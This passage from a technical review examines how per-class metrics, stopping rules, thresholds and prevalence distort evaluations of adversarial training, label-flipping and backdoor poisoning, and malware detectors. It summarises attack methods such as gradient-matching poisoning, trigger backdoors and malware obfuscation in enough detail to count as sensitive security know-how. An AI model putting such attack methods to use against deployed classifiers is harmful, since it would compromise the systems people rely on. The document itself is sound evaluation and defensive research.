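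| C | Li and Liu | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | FRL | 49.0% | 28.6% |
| C | Li and Liu | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | WAT | 49.1% | 30.7% |
| D | Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | Standard adversarial training | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| D | Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | CFOL | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| E | Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | Standard adversarial training | 46.4% | 12.6% |
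| E | Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | CFOL | 44.4% | 20.7% |

Most of the methods raise the worst class by four to nine points and lower the average by zero to eight points. The larger network has a higher average than ResNet-18 with every method, but with TRADES its worst class is no better.

Comparing results across sets can be very misleading because the baselines differ by about as much as most of these methods gain, even though the network design and the attack are the same. In set E, CFOL's worst class scores 20.7%, compared with 12.6% for the baseline. But plain TRADES scores 21.7% in set B, so a comparison across the two sets could make CFOL appear useless.

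Measured robustness also depends on the attack. For standard adversarial training, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered average accuracy by five points and worst-class accuracy by almost 11.

Even within set A, the methods are not perfectly comparable, because *DAFA* ran each one with its original code and the training settings differed. FRL's worst-class accuracy also varies widely between studies. It is about 26% in sets A and B but 35% on one of Jin and colleagues' networks.

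### When the ranking changes

In set A, CFA has the highest average accuracy under attack, and DAFA has the highest worst-class accuracy. WAT's worst-class accuracy is one point higher than CFA's, but its average is 4.5 points lower. BAT has the highest worst-class accuracy on clean images, at 74.0%, but the lowest under attack, so choosing a method by its clean worst-class accuracy would select the one that leaves cats easiest to attack.

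Ranking the methods by variance between classes gives yet another order. Li and Liu found that CSL had by far the most equal accuracy across classes under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a standard deviation of about 5 points compared with 16 for TRADES. CSL also had the lowest average accuracy, 41.6% compared with 50.4%, so part of this equality came from lower accuracy on the strong classes.

Li and Liu propose a score, ρ, to combine the average and the worst class. If a method changes the worst-class accuracy from $W$ to $W'$ and the average from $A$ to $A'$, then

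$$\rho = \frac{W' - W}{W} - \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

In set A, ρ puts DAFA first with 0.42, followed by CFA with 0.32 and WAT with 0.27.

The score ρ divides by $W$, so it becomes erratic when the worst class starts near zero. On CIFAR-100 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, FRL raised the worst class from 1% to 2%, which is one more correctly classified test image. Its average accuracy fell by 2.5 points, yet it scored 0.90, about twice WAT's highest score on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the one-image gain disappeared and FRL scored −0.11. DAFA's score of 0.73 on CIFAR-100 likewise reflects a gain of only one point in the worst class.

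### Choosing the epoch

Wei and colleagues found that worst-class robustness can differ by nearly ten points between neighbouring epochs. The methods gain less than that, so the choice of stopping epoch could hide or imitate an improvement in any of these comparisons. CFA averages the network's weights over several epochs, which may explain why its worst-class accuracy varied so little between seeds in set A. Its standard deviation was 0.04 points, compared with more than one point for every other method.

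Pethick and colleagues' results suggest that stopping training at a better epoch can itself raise accuracy on the worst class. In set D, they first stopped training when average robust accuracy on held-out images was highest, then repeated the comparison, stopping when worst-class accuracy was highest.

| Stopped at the best | Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Standard adversarial training | 51.4% | 23.5% |
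| Average | CFOL | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| Worst class | Standard adversarial training | 49.1% | 28.6% |
| Worst class | CFOL | 49.4% | 32.6% |

The new stopping rule raised standard adversarial training's accuracy on the worst class by five points and lowered its average accuracy by 2.3 points. The rule made little difference to CFOL, so CFOL's advantage over standard training on the worst class shrank from 8.5 points to four. Studies that compare a new method with standard adversarial training should therefore use the same stopping rules for both, including one based on worst-class accuracy.

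### Unequal class sizes

The results above all come from balanced datasets, where weak classes are weak for reasons other than a lack of examples. Real datasets are often long-tailed, with many examples of a few classes and few of the rest. In these datasets, a class can be weak because it is rare, because it resembles another class, or for both reasons.

Pethick and colleagues tested CFOL on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 5,000 training images and its smallest 500. Standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 40.7% on average and 21.4% on the worst class. The usual form of CFOL, which starts by sampling all classes equally often, raised worst-class robust accuracy by less than a point. A version that starts from the actual class frequencies, and keeps mixing them into the sampling during training, raised it to 25.9% and lowered the average by 0.7 points.

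The second version did better, which is surprising because it draws rare classes less often to begin with. The difference may be due to chance. CFOL's worst-class accuracy varies by several points between training runs, so one result per version isn't enough to establish a gain of this size. Pethick and colleagues also chose the stopping point on the test set in this experiment, which makes all the figures slightly too high.

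On long-tailed data, a tester should list each class's training size next to its TPR, because even the macro-TPR can hide weak rare classes, as it did in Wang and colleagues' results. To find out whether a class is weak because it is rare or because it resembles other classes, the tester could retrain with the same total number of images but make a different class rare. If cats are still the weakest class when they are common, a lack of examples is not the cause.

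## Training-data poisoning aimed at a class or a single input

An attacker who poisons training data can choose which class, or even which single image, the model gets wrong, whereas nobody chose cats to be the weakest class in CIFAR-10. Measuring each class's true positive rate (TPR) on clean test images will reveal an attack that flips enough labels in one class. The same test can't detect a well-made backdoor, and an attack on one image changes a class's TPR too little to measure.

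### Flipping the labels of one class

In a federated learning experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues, malicious participants relabelled all their pictures of dogs as cats. When 40% of the participants were malicious, the true positive rate for dogs fell from 69.2% to zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, a drop that could be mistaken for the result of a slightly worse training run.

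Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them should by itself have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by 3.9, so the other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of TPR between them. The next table shows where such gains come from. Its figures are changes in percentage points when 10% of participants were malicious, averaged over ten runs. The last three rows are from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. The change in accuracy is calculated from the other columns.

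| Labels flipped | TPR of source class | TPR of target class | Sum over the other eight classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane to bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 | −0.44 |
| Car to truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | −0.38 |
| Dog to cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | −0.30 |
| Trousers to dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Coat to shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | −0.75 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | −0.61 |

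A model trained on dogs labelled "cat" predicts "cat" more often, so it also classifies more real cats correctly. In the dog-to-cat attack, this gain offset half the loss on dogs. Tolpegin and colleagues describe the change in the target class as a loss, but the signs in their table show a gain, which also fits the fall in accuracy at 40%.

The higher TPR for cats comes with lower precision. The original model classified 200 of the 1,000 dogs as cats and 692 correctly. If the poisoned model classified all 892 of these dogs as cats, its precision for cats would be at most 1,000/1,892, or 53%, even if it recognised every cat. Tolpegin and colleagues don't report precision, but a tester looking for flipped labels should check each class's precision as well as its TPR.

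They conclude that the attack hardly affects the other eight classes. Their evidence is a sum in which gains and losses can cancel, so one class could have lost two points while another gained two.

Small attacks are harder to notice. With 4% of participants malicious, the TPR for dogs fell by only 3.2 points. A TPR of 69% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the result also varies between training runs. Tolpegin and colleagues could average ten runs, but someone checking a deployed model has only one. The damage can also grow suddenly. For trousers, the loss rose from 2.4 points with 20% malicious participants to 40 points with 30%.

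The tester may also have no original model to compare with, because in federated learning nobody holds all the data. With a TPR of 62%, dogs would then look like an ordinary weak class. One clue is the direction of the errors. If cats and dogs are merely hard to tell apart, the model usually makes mistakes both ways, but if dogs were relabelled as cats in the training data, it mistakes more dogs for cats and fewer cats for dogs.

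The result also depends on which training round the tester measures. In each round, the server picks five of the 50 participants and averages their updates. If five of the 50 are malicious, about 58% of rounds include none of them. In experiments where the poisoning began after round 75, the final TPR for dogs was 57.5% if the last round included a malicious participant and 73.1% if it didn't. For coats, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. A tester should therefore measure each class over the last several rounds.

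Tolpegin and colleagues also propose a defence meant to identify the malicious participants. For each class that might be under attack, the server takes the part of every participant's update that feeds into that class's output and compresses it to two numbers. When they plotted these numbers, the malicious updates formed a separate cluster, even when only one participant in 50 was malicious. But they don't report the TPR of a model trained without the suspects. The closest evidence that removing them would help is that the source class usually recovered by the end of training when poisoning stopped after round 75.

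An average can't show whether flipped labels damaged one class or all of them. Khan and Abusager gave random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST training digits, and one classifier lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 7.2 points of macro-F1. Because the two scores fell by similar amounts, they infer that the damage was spread across classes. That is probably true of random flips, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Suppose a model classifies 90% of each of ten equal classes correctly, and an attack halves the true-positive rate of one class, with the new errors spread evenly over the other nine. Accuracy then falls by 4.5 points and macro-F1 by 5.2, although only one class has lost correct answers.

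### Success rates for pairs of classes

For an attack that moves items of a source class $s$ to a target class $t$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{items of } s \text{ that the model assigns to } t \text{ under the attack}}{\text{all items of } s}$$

The label-flipping attack doesn't change the test images, so this rate is one cell of the clean confusion matrix divided by the size of the class. The tester should report the original model's rate next to it.

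With ten classes there are 90 such pairs, and Tolpegin and colleagues' results suggest that all of them should be checked, not only those that the original model already confuses. In four of six comparisons on CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack was on planes and birds, the pair that the original model confused least. In Fashion-MNIST, flipping coats to shirts generally did more damage than flipping shirts to T-shirts, which the original model confused more than twice as often. One confusion matrix contains all 90 rates, so checking every pair for flipped labels takes no extra tests.

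### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves differently only when the attacker's trigger is present. It could give the same answer as the original model on every clean image, and then all its clean scores, including its confusion matrix, would be identical. Breaking clean results down more finely therefore can't be relied on to reveal a backdoor.

Khan and Abusager's results come close to this. The table shows three of their 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and poisoning rate. The trigger is the white square described earlier.

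| Dataset and classifier | Training images poisoned | Clean accuracy, before and after | Macro-F1, before and after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random forest | 5% | 94.8%, 94.8% | 0.947, 0.947 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 5% | 83.0%, 82.3% | 0.829, 0.822 | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 20% | 76.7%, 73.4% | 0.766, 0.734 | 99.4% |

The support vector machine lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy in the backdoor tests, more than any other classifier. A tester might notice the loss but couldn't tell that a backdoor had caused it.

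Khan and Abusager used one random seed and 2,000 test images per dataset. The evidence that the attack works is still convincing, because its success rate was above 96% in all 18 combinations. The small changes in macro-F1 are less reliable, and the paper gives no scores for individual classes. A 0.002 fall in macro-F1 could come from a 0.02 fall in one class, or a larger one if other classes improved.

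Pooling the source classes can hide just as much. The pooled ASR covers about 1,800 images from nine classes, and a rate of 96.7% means the attack failed on 60 of them. If those 60 all came from one class of 200 images, that class's ASR would be 70%. This matters more when someone tests a defence. A defence that cuts the pooled ASR from 100% to 10% might have stopped the attack completely in eight classes and left the ASR at 90% in the ninth.

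A tester who knows the trigger can add it to the test images and build a second confusion matrix, with a separate ASR for each source class. A tester who doesn't know the trigger needs other evidence, such as the training labels. If 5% means 5% of all 8,000 training images, Khan and Abusager relabelled 400 images as the target class, which originally had only about 800. Anyone who expected equal classes would then have noticed that this one was about 50% too large. A subtler attacker would poison fewer images or leave the labels correct.

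### Poisoning aimed at one image

An attack on a single CIFAR-10 image changes its class's TPR by at most 0.1 points. To measure the attack's success, the tester therefore has to poison the training data, train a model and check how it classifies that image.

Xu and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of targeted poisoning. (They are a different group from the one that compared cats and cars under adversarial training.) The attacker may alter 1% of the training images, but the changes must be too small for people to notice and the labels must stay correct. In the main attack, gradient matching, the attacker alters the images so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label.

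They attacked 100 test images of planes, trying to make models misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. They trained eight models for each of these 900 attacks. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 78.9%, but few attacks had a rate near that average. All eight models made the desired error in 58.7% of the attacks, while fewer than 40% of the models did in 17.4% of the attacks.

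Eight trials give only a rough estimate of any one attack's success rate. Even if all eight succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 100%. But some images are much easier to poison than others, and chance doesn't explain the overall pattern. If every attack had a true success rate of 78.9%, only about 15% would succeed in all eight trials, and about 1% would succeed in three or fewer.

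An average over randomly chosen images can therefore make a defence look better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 images have an ASR of 100% and the other 40 have an ASR of 47.5%, for an average of 79%. A defence that protects only those 40 lowers the average to 60%. But an attacker who can choose among the 100 images would pick one of the other 60 and succeed as often as before.

Splitting the ASR by pairs of classes helps only a little. Xu and colleagues picked 100 images from each class and compared how often the attacker could move them into each wrong class. The table shows the average ASR for the hardest and easiest wrong classes.

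| True class | Hardest wrong class | Easiest wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57% | 74% |
| Bird | 60% | 84% |
| Ship | 67% | 93% |
| Horse | 69% | 87% |
| Truck | 80% | 95% |
| Car | 83% | 90% |
| Frog | 83% | 98% |
| Deer | 86% | 99% |
| Dog | 91% | 98% |
| Cat | 92% | 99% |

Cats are again the most vulnerable. But the image matters more than the pair of classes. For planes, choosing a different wrong class changes the average by 17 points, while the standard deviation between images is about 40 points.

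Half of the images tested in each class were the easiest for models trained on clean data to classify and half were the hardest, so these averages don't represent typical images. Xu and colleagues ranked the images by training 100 models on clean data for 40 epochs each and checking after every epoch whether the model classified each image correctly. They call the share of correct answers the ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). For planes, the ASR averaged 47% over the 50 images with the highest EPA and 94% over the 50 with the lowest.

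Some of that difference may not be due to poisoning. Clean models often misclassify images with a low EPA, and sometimes already predict the attacker's target class. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class for this reason before computing the scores in the table, but they don't mention doing so for the comparison of 47% with 94%. One of their examples, a picture of a car with an ASR of 99%, has an EPA of 0.03, which means clean models almost never classified it as a car.

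Attacks that tried to get planes classified as birds give a cleaner comparison. One group of images had an average EPA of 0.996, and a second group had 0.925. By the end of training, clean models were more than 99% confident in the right answer for both groups, but the attack still succeeded 47% of the time on the first group and 91% on the second. A clean model's correct and confident answer therefore doesn't mean an image is hard to poison.

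EPA is much less useful for predicting the ASR of ordinary images. For 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the ASR was −0.14 under gradient matching and −0.51 under another attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the images with the lowest EPA were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect this happened because their models had not learned the dataset well enough.

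The difference between images also depends on how much data the attacker can poison. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the ASR for dogs was 96% for high-EPA images and 99% for low-EPA images. With 0.1% poisoned, or 50 images, the rates were 26% and 66%, respectively. A defence tested only at 1% might appear useless even if it would stop a weaker attacker.

Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should report the ASR on the images that are hardest to poison, because security is about the worst case. Those images are the worst case for the attacker, so this measure suits a paper proposing a powerful attack. Someone testing a defence should instead report the ASR on the images that are easiest to poison among those the original model classifies correctly. Since an attacker may care about one particular image, it also helps to report how many images have an ASR above, say, 50% before and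 after the defence.

### SecureLearn

Some defences against poisoning use a form of adversarial training, but their published results are mostly averages over classes. Paracha's SecureLearn is meant to work against any poisoning attack and with many kinds of classifier. It has three steps:

1. For each training item, find its seven nearest neighbours. If enough of them agree on a label (40% of the votes), give the item that label.
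2. Remove items whose features lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Add slightly altered copies of items near the decision boundary, and train on everything. Paracha calls this step feature-oriented adversarial training (FORT).

For a feature $x_i$ to which the model gives the importance score $f_i$, FORT changes the feature by

$$0.01 \times \mathrm{sgn}(f_i x_i + 0.001)$$

Unlike the min-max training described at the start, FORT doesn't search for the change that most increases the loss. If the features and the importance scores are never negative, as is usual for pixel brightness and common importance measures, the sign is always positive, so FORT adds 0.01 to every feature, whatever the model has learned. Unless the data have been centred around zero first, this makes pictures very slightly brighter.

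Paracha evaluates SecureLearn along three dimensions, which the thesis calls a 3D evaluation matrix: the poisoning attack, the data cleaning and the adversarial training. Each part of the evaluation combines two of them. One part compares the cleaning with two older defences under three attacks, another measures what FORT adds under the same attacks, and the last tests the whole method as the poisoned share rises from 10% to 20%. The tests cover four kinds of classifier and three datasets.

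Class is not one of the three dimensions, although one of the attacks targets a class. In this *subpopulation attack*, the attacker copies the training items of a randomly chosen class, gives the copies the label of another class and adds them to the data. The obvious scores to report are the TPR of the copied class and the precision of the other class, but the thesis reports only one recall and one F1 for each model, presumably averaged over all classes.

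The thesis claims accuracy above 90% for every model, and recall and F1 above 75%. It notes one exception, naive Bayes on MNIST, whose recall was about 57%. But MNIST's ten classes are nearly equal in size, so average recall and accuracy should be almost the same, and a model can't have 57% recall with 90% accuracy.

The likeliest explanation is that the thesis computes accuracy for one class at a time and counts true negatives as correct. Each wrong answer then counts as a mistake for two classes, the true one and the predicted one, and as correct for all the rest. If a model classifies a share $a$ of the items correctly, its average accuracy over $K$ classes is

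$$1 - \frac{2(1-a)}{K}$$

With ten classes and $a$ at 57%, the formula gives 91%. Averaged over the three datasets, it gives about 95% for naive Bayes and 96% for decision trees, close to the 94% and 96% in the thesis. If this explanation is right, a model that guessed at random among ten classes would score 82%, and an accuracy above 90% means only that the model classifies at least half of the items correctly.

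The table compares the two scores on MNIST with 20% of the labels randomly changed. The values in the last column come from the formula, with recall taken as the share of correct answers.

| Classifier with SecureLearn | Recall | F1 | Accuracy implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.4% | 80.7% | 96.7% |
| Decision tree | 77.4% | 74.5% | 95.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.2% | 54.4% | 91.4% |
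| Neural network | 97.3% | 97.3% | 99.5% |

Naive Bayes probably does badly on MNIST for reasons unrelated to poisoning, since its recall hardly changes between 10% and 20% poison. The table of recall and F1 has no rows for the original model or for a poisoned model without a defence, so it doesn't show how much damage SecureLearn repaired.

The comparison with older defences on MNIST is also unreliable. For one of these defences, all nine recall figures for random forests on MNIST match, to two decimal places, those on IRIS, a dataset of 150 flowers, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

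Relabelling could harm particular classes by giving clean items the wrong label. When Paracha tested SecureLearn on MNIST with a random forest, it restored the correct label to between 30% and 49% of the poisoned items. The thesis doesn't report how many clean items SecureLearn mislabelled, or which classes they came from. Items of a rare class, or unusual items of a common one, are the most likely to have neighbours from another class, so a tester should count the mislabelled clean items by class.

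### FLORAL

In FLORAL, described earlier, Bal and colleagues flip the labels of influential training points and leave the inputs unchanged. They describe this as a game in which the model moves first and the attacker replies. They prove that training converges to an equilibrium of this game if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and the steps are small enough. The proof concerns the model's weights and doesn't guarantee any class's TPR.

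FLORAL reportedly keeps a higher robust accuracy than other methods as the attacker flips more labels. Its evaluation also includes three published label-flipping attacks, but these try to increase the model's overall error, which is not the aim of an attacker who only relabels dogs as cats. During training, FLORAL can flip labels in both directions between two classes, and these flips partly cancel each other's effect on the boundary. A model trained this way may therefore be less prepared for flips that all go one way.

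The choice of points may also treat classes unequally. In a support vector machine, each training point has a weight $\lambda_i$ that measures its influence, and training keeps the total weight of the two classes equal:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{class } 1} \lambda_i = \sum_{i \in \text{class } 2} \lambda_i$$

Suppose 100 points of a common class and 25 points of a rare class influence the model, and the weights in each class sum to 50. The average weight is then 0.5 in the common class and 2 in the rare one. FLORAL picks from the points with the highest weights, so it would mostly flip labels in the rare class. This might make the model more robust to attacks on that class, or it might leave too few correctly labeled examples to learn from.

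The same thing can happen when all classes are the same size. For more than two classes, FLORAL separates each class from all the others combined and uses a different attacker for each task. With ten equal classes, each class is outnumbered nine to one in its own task. To find out whether FLORAL helps or harms the outnumbered class, a tester would have to compare that class's TPR and precision with FLORAL to those from a support vector machine trained on the same poisoned labels without it.

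## Detectors with two classes: thresholds, rare positives and groups

A malware detector gives each file a score and classifies it as malicious if the score is above a threshold, and as benign otherwise. Retraining the detector on manipulated malware, all labelled malicious, can raise its scores for files in general. Its true positive rate (TPR) then rises simply because it flags more files, both malicious and benign.

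### Matching the false-positive rate

A tester can check for this by comparing the two models' TPRs under attack at the same false-positive rate (FPR), here the share of benign files that the detector flags. This requires moving the thresholds but no retraining. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Threshold | FPR | TPR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | usual | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| Original | lowered | 1% | 0.91 |
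| Retrained | usual | 1% | 0.90 |
| Retrained | raised | 0.1% | 0.69 |

The original model does as well as the retrained one once its threshold is low enough to flag 1% of benign files, so retraining was unnecessary for the 20-point rise in TPR that it seems to produce at the usual thresholds. The gain would have been real if the retrained model had caught 85% of attacked malware at an FPR of 0.1%.

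The tester should choose the threshold on benign files that are not in the test set. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) criticises the common practice of choosing it from the test set's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. The test set is not available when a detector is deployed, and using it to choose the threshold can make the reported TPR wrong by more than 30% of its value.

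Measuring a low FPR also requires many benign files. With 1,000 files, an FPR of 0.1% is one false positive. With 10,000, it is ten, and the 95% Wilson interval still runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) points out that two curves can have the same area and very different TPRs at a particular FPR. It prefers the TPR at one very low FPR, because users may abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms. The drawback is that the result holds only at that FPR, so it makes sense to test at several, as Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) do in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*

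Changing the threshold can also mean rerunning the attack. MalGuise, the attack Li and colleagues use, reroutes calls inside a program without changing what the program does. It stops as soon as the score drops below the detector's threshold, so a lower threshold will catch a file that only just evades the original one. PGD doesn't have this problem because it keeps raising the loss regardless of the threshold.

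### Precision when malware is rare

Let π be the prevalence of malware. Out of $N$ files, πN are malicious and the detector catches a share TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign and it flags a share FPR of those. Dividing the malware it catches by everything it flags gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

and the same substitution in the formula for F1 gives

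$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi + \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The next table applies these to the invented detectors at their usual thresholds, where retraining raises the TPR under attack from 0.70 to 0.90 and the FPR from 0.1% to 1%. Each case has 1,000 malicious files.

| Benign files | Model | Malware caught | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Original | 700 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.82 |
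| 1,000 | Retrained | 900 | 10 | 0.989 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 700 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | Retrained | 900 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The models and the attack are the same in both halves of the table. After retraining, F1 rises on the balanced test set but falls sharply on the realistic one, because the retrained model finds 200 more malicious files but also raises 9,000 more false alarms. The two models have equal F1 scores at about 33,000 benign files, or a prevalence of 3%. On any test set with a larger share of malware, the retrained model has the higher F1.

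According to Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high TPR, but researchers still don't have a clear idea how low the rate must be. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the dependence of precision on prevalence through earlier work, including a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier that contrasts precision with ROC curves, which don't depend on prevalence. *Echelon* (2021) checked whether prevalence affects TPR and FPR by testing a malware detector at benign-to-malware ratios such as 5:1 and 10:1, and found similar rates.

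*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) still recommends precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that they are misleading if the test set contains too much malware. To avoid this problem, a tester can measure the TPR and FPR on whatever files are available and use the formula to calculate the precision for the prevalence expected in use.

Some attacked test sets change the prevalence by accident. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) adds manipulated copies of the malware to the clean test set and leaves the benign files unchanged. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 clean malicious files and 700 of their manipulated copies, with ten false positives. Its precision rises from 98.9% on the clean set to 99.4% on the combined set, so it appears to improve under attack. Its recall on the combined set is 80%, although it catches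 only 70% of the manipulated files.

### Adversarial training at a fixed FPR

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) test adversarial training the right way in *One Detector Fits All*. Their detector looks for malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The attack rewrites a package's source code without changing what it does, for example by encoding web addresses or adding useless code, and searches for the version that lowers the detector's score most. They ran the attack separately against each model. The TPRs below are all at an FPR of 1%.

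| Detector | Clean malware | Attacked malware |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| Retrained | 95.6% | 86.8% |

A gain of more than 62 points at the same FPR can't come from flagging more benign packages. But the training and test attacks draw on the same set of code changes, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to other changes. Each of the five test sets also has only about 670 benign packages, so a 1% FPR is about seven false positives.

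They then ran both models on everything uploaded to PyPI over 80 days, where 354 of about 122,000 releases were malicious. The retrained model's TPR was 69.5% and its precision 16.9%. On the first dataset, where nearly half the packages are malicious, its TPR and FPR give a precision of about 99%. Precision fell mostly because malicious releases are much rarer on PyPI. If the TPR had stayed at 95.6%, precision there would still have been only about 22%.

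The advantage of adversarial training almost disappeared in this test. The retrained model found 246 malicious packages and the original found 242, with 1,210 false positives each. Together they found 254, of which 12 were found only by the retrained model and eight only by the original. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5. Among the packages that used obfuscation, the retrained model found seven that the original missed, and the original found one that the retrained model missed. That difference is at least in the expected direction, with a p-value of 0.07.

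Even the four extra packages may be due to luck. Montaruli and colleagues tried ten different amounts of adversarial training data on these uploads and kept the best. The other nine all found fewer malicious packages than the original model. All 11 models had between 1,210 and 1,220 false positives, just within 1% of the benign releases, which suggests the thresholds were fitted to the same data. A later batch of uploads gives a fairer comparison because the amount of adversarial data was already fixed. On that batch, the retrained model found 153 of 216 malicious packages and the original found 147, at almost the same FPR.

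The acceptable FPR depends on who has to read the alerts. PyPI dropped an earlier malware scanner after two years because it raised too many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues tuned their final detector to an FPR of 0.1% for PyPI, where it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false positives a day, a precision of 53%. For a company that used only 1,596 packages, they could raise the FPR to 10% and still produce little more than one false positive a day.

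Even at a fixed FPR, the attack success rate can fall while the detector gets worse. Li and colleagues studied a detector that adapts every month to new malware. The MalGuise attack succeeded against it 13% of the time, and training on attacked versions of recent malware cut this to 5.1%. Adding attacked versions of older malware cut it further, to 3.2%, but lowered malware detection by 32% to 44%. If the success rate counts only malware that the detector would otherwise catch, and the clean TPR was 90% before the older malware was added, the TPR under attack would have fallen from about 85% to 59% or less.

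They also found that models trained against PGD were no better protected against MalGuise, and that models trained against MalGuise remained fully vulnerable to PGD.

### A study that let the FPR rise

Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, report that adversarial training improved a Windows malware detector on both clean and attacked files. They trained a neural network on numerical features of files, used FGSM to alter the features of the malicious ones, and trained a second network on the original and altered data. The test set had 13,494 benign and 13,541 malicious files. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

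| Clean test files | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Precision | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.912 | 0.934 |
| FPR | 0.34% | 0.92% |

The FPR was not held fixed and nearly tripled, with the number of benign files flagged rising from about 46 to about 124. The extra 4.3 points of TPR may be a real improvement, or the original network might have achieved them with a lower threshold. The paper gives no ROC curve, so there is no way to tell which.

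Lobascio and colleagues acknowledge the extra false alarms but consider the trade-off worthwhile because accuracy and F1 both rose. Those gains depend on a test set in which half the files are malware. If one file in 100 were malicious, the same TPRs and FPRs would give a precision of about 71% for the original network and 49% for the retrained one, and F1 would fall from 0.77 to 0.63.

The evidence of robustness is weaker still. For each of five attacks, they added manipulated malware to the clean test set and reported one recall for the mixture. With GAMMA, which inserts content from benign programs, the recall was 88.5% for the original network and 91.6% for the retrained one. Both figures are higher than on clean malware alone. If the mixture contains all the clean malware plus the 6,857 files made with GAMMA, the recall on the manipulated files alone is 97.0% for the original network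 and 97.7% for the retrained one. For the other four attacks, it is between 98% and 100% for both networks.

The attacks hardly worked on either network. This is to be expected, because the manipulated files came from an earlier study whose attacks were designed to evade a different detector, MalConv. The original network had at most three points left to gain.

These calculated rates are tentative because the published figures don't quite fit the description of the test sets. The original network's precision on the GAMMA mixture was 89.9%, which implies about 2,000 false positives, but there should have been 46 if the benign files were the same as before.

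### A high F1 that hides missed attacks

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, show that F1 on clean files is a poor guide to how a classifier performs under attack. They used five programs that modify malware automatically to create about 78,000 manipulated files, and trained classifiers with and without some of them. The files are in two sets, one labelled by malware family and the other by type, such as spyware.

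| Classifier | F1 on clean test files | Manipulated malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| Family set, no manipulated files in training | 0.9960 | 26.1% |
| Family set, 0.5% manipulated files labelled benign | 0.9960 | 92.8% |
| Type set, no manipulated files in training | 0.9871 | 72.9% |

The first classifier looks almost perfect by F1 but misses a quarter of the manipulated malware. After a small amount of poisoning, it misses nearly all of the manipulated malware, yet F1 is the same to four decimal places because the test set for F1 contains no manipulated files. On a balanced test set in which all the malware was manipulated, F1 would be about 0.85 before the poisoning and 0.13 after it, assuming few false positives in both cases.

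The 26.1% probably understates the problem, because the modifying programs worked against other detectors and not against this classifier.

When Košťál and Jureček correctly labelled all or 90% of the added files as malicious, which amounts to adversarial training, the family-set classifiers generally missed less of the manipulated malware than before. When they labelled 20% or more of the added files as benign, the classifiers missed considerably more of it.

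They report only F1 on clean files for the correctly labelled case, so the FPR could have risen unnoticed. F1 never fell below 0.9959 there. By the same reasoning that bounds the TPR, precision must have been at least 99.2%, but on a balanced test set the FPR could have been as high as 0.8%. The first classifier's precision of 0.9999 corresponds to an FPR of about 0.01%, and a rise from that to 0.8% would make a detector unusable in daily use.

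### Groups within a class

The TPR of the "malicious" class is an average over many kinds of malware. Košťál and Jureček tested their family-set classifier, which had an F1 of 0.996, on the files from the type set. It caught only 27.5% of the malware there, with a precision of 0.9995. They attribute this to the family set having few families and many similar files. A defence can likewise raise the TPR of the whole class by improving detection of only the common families.

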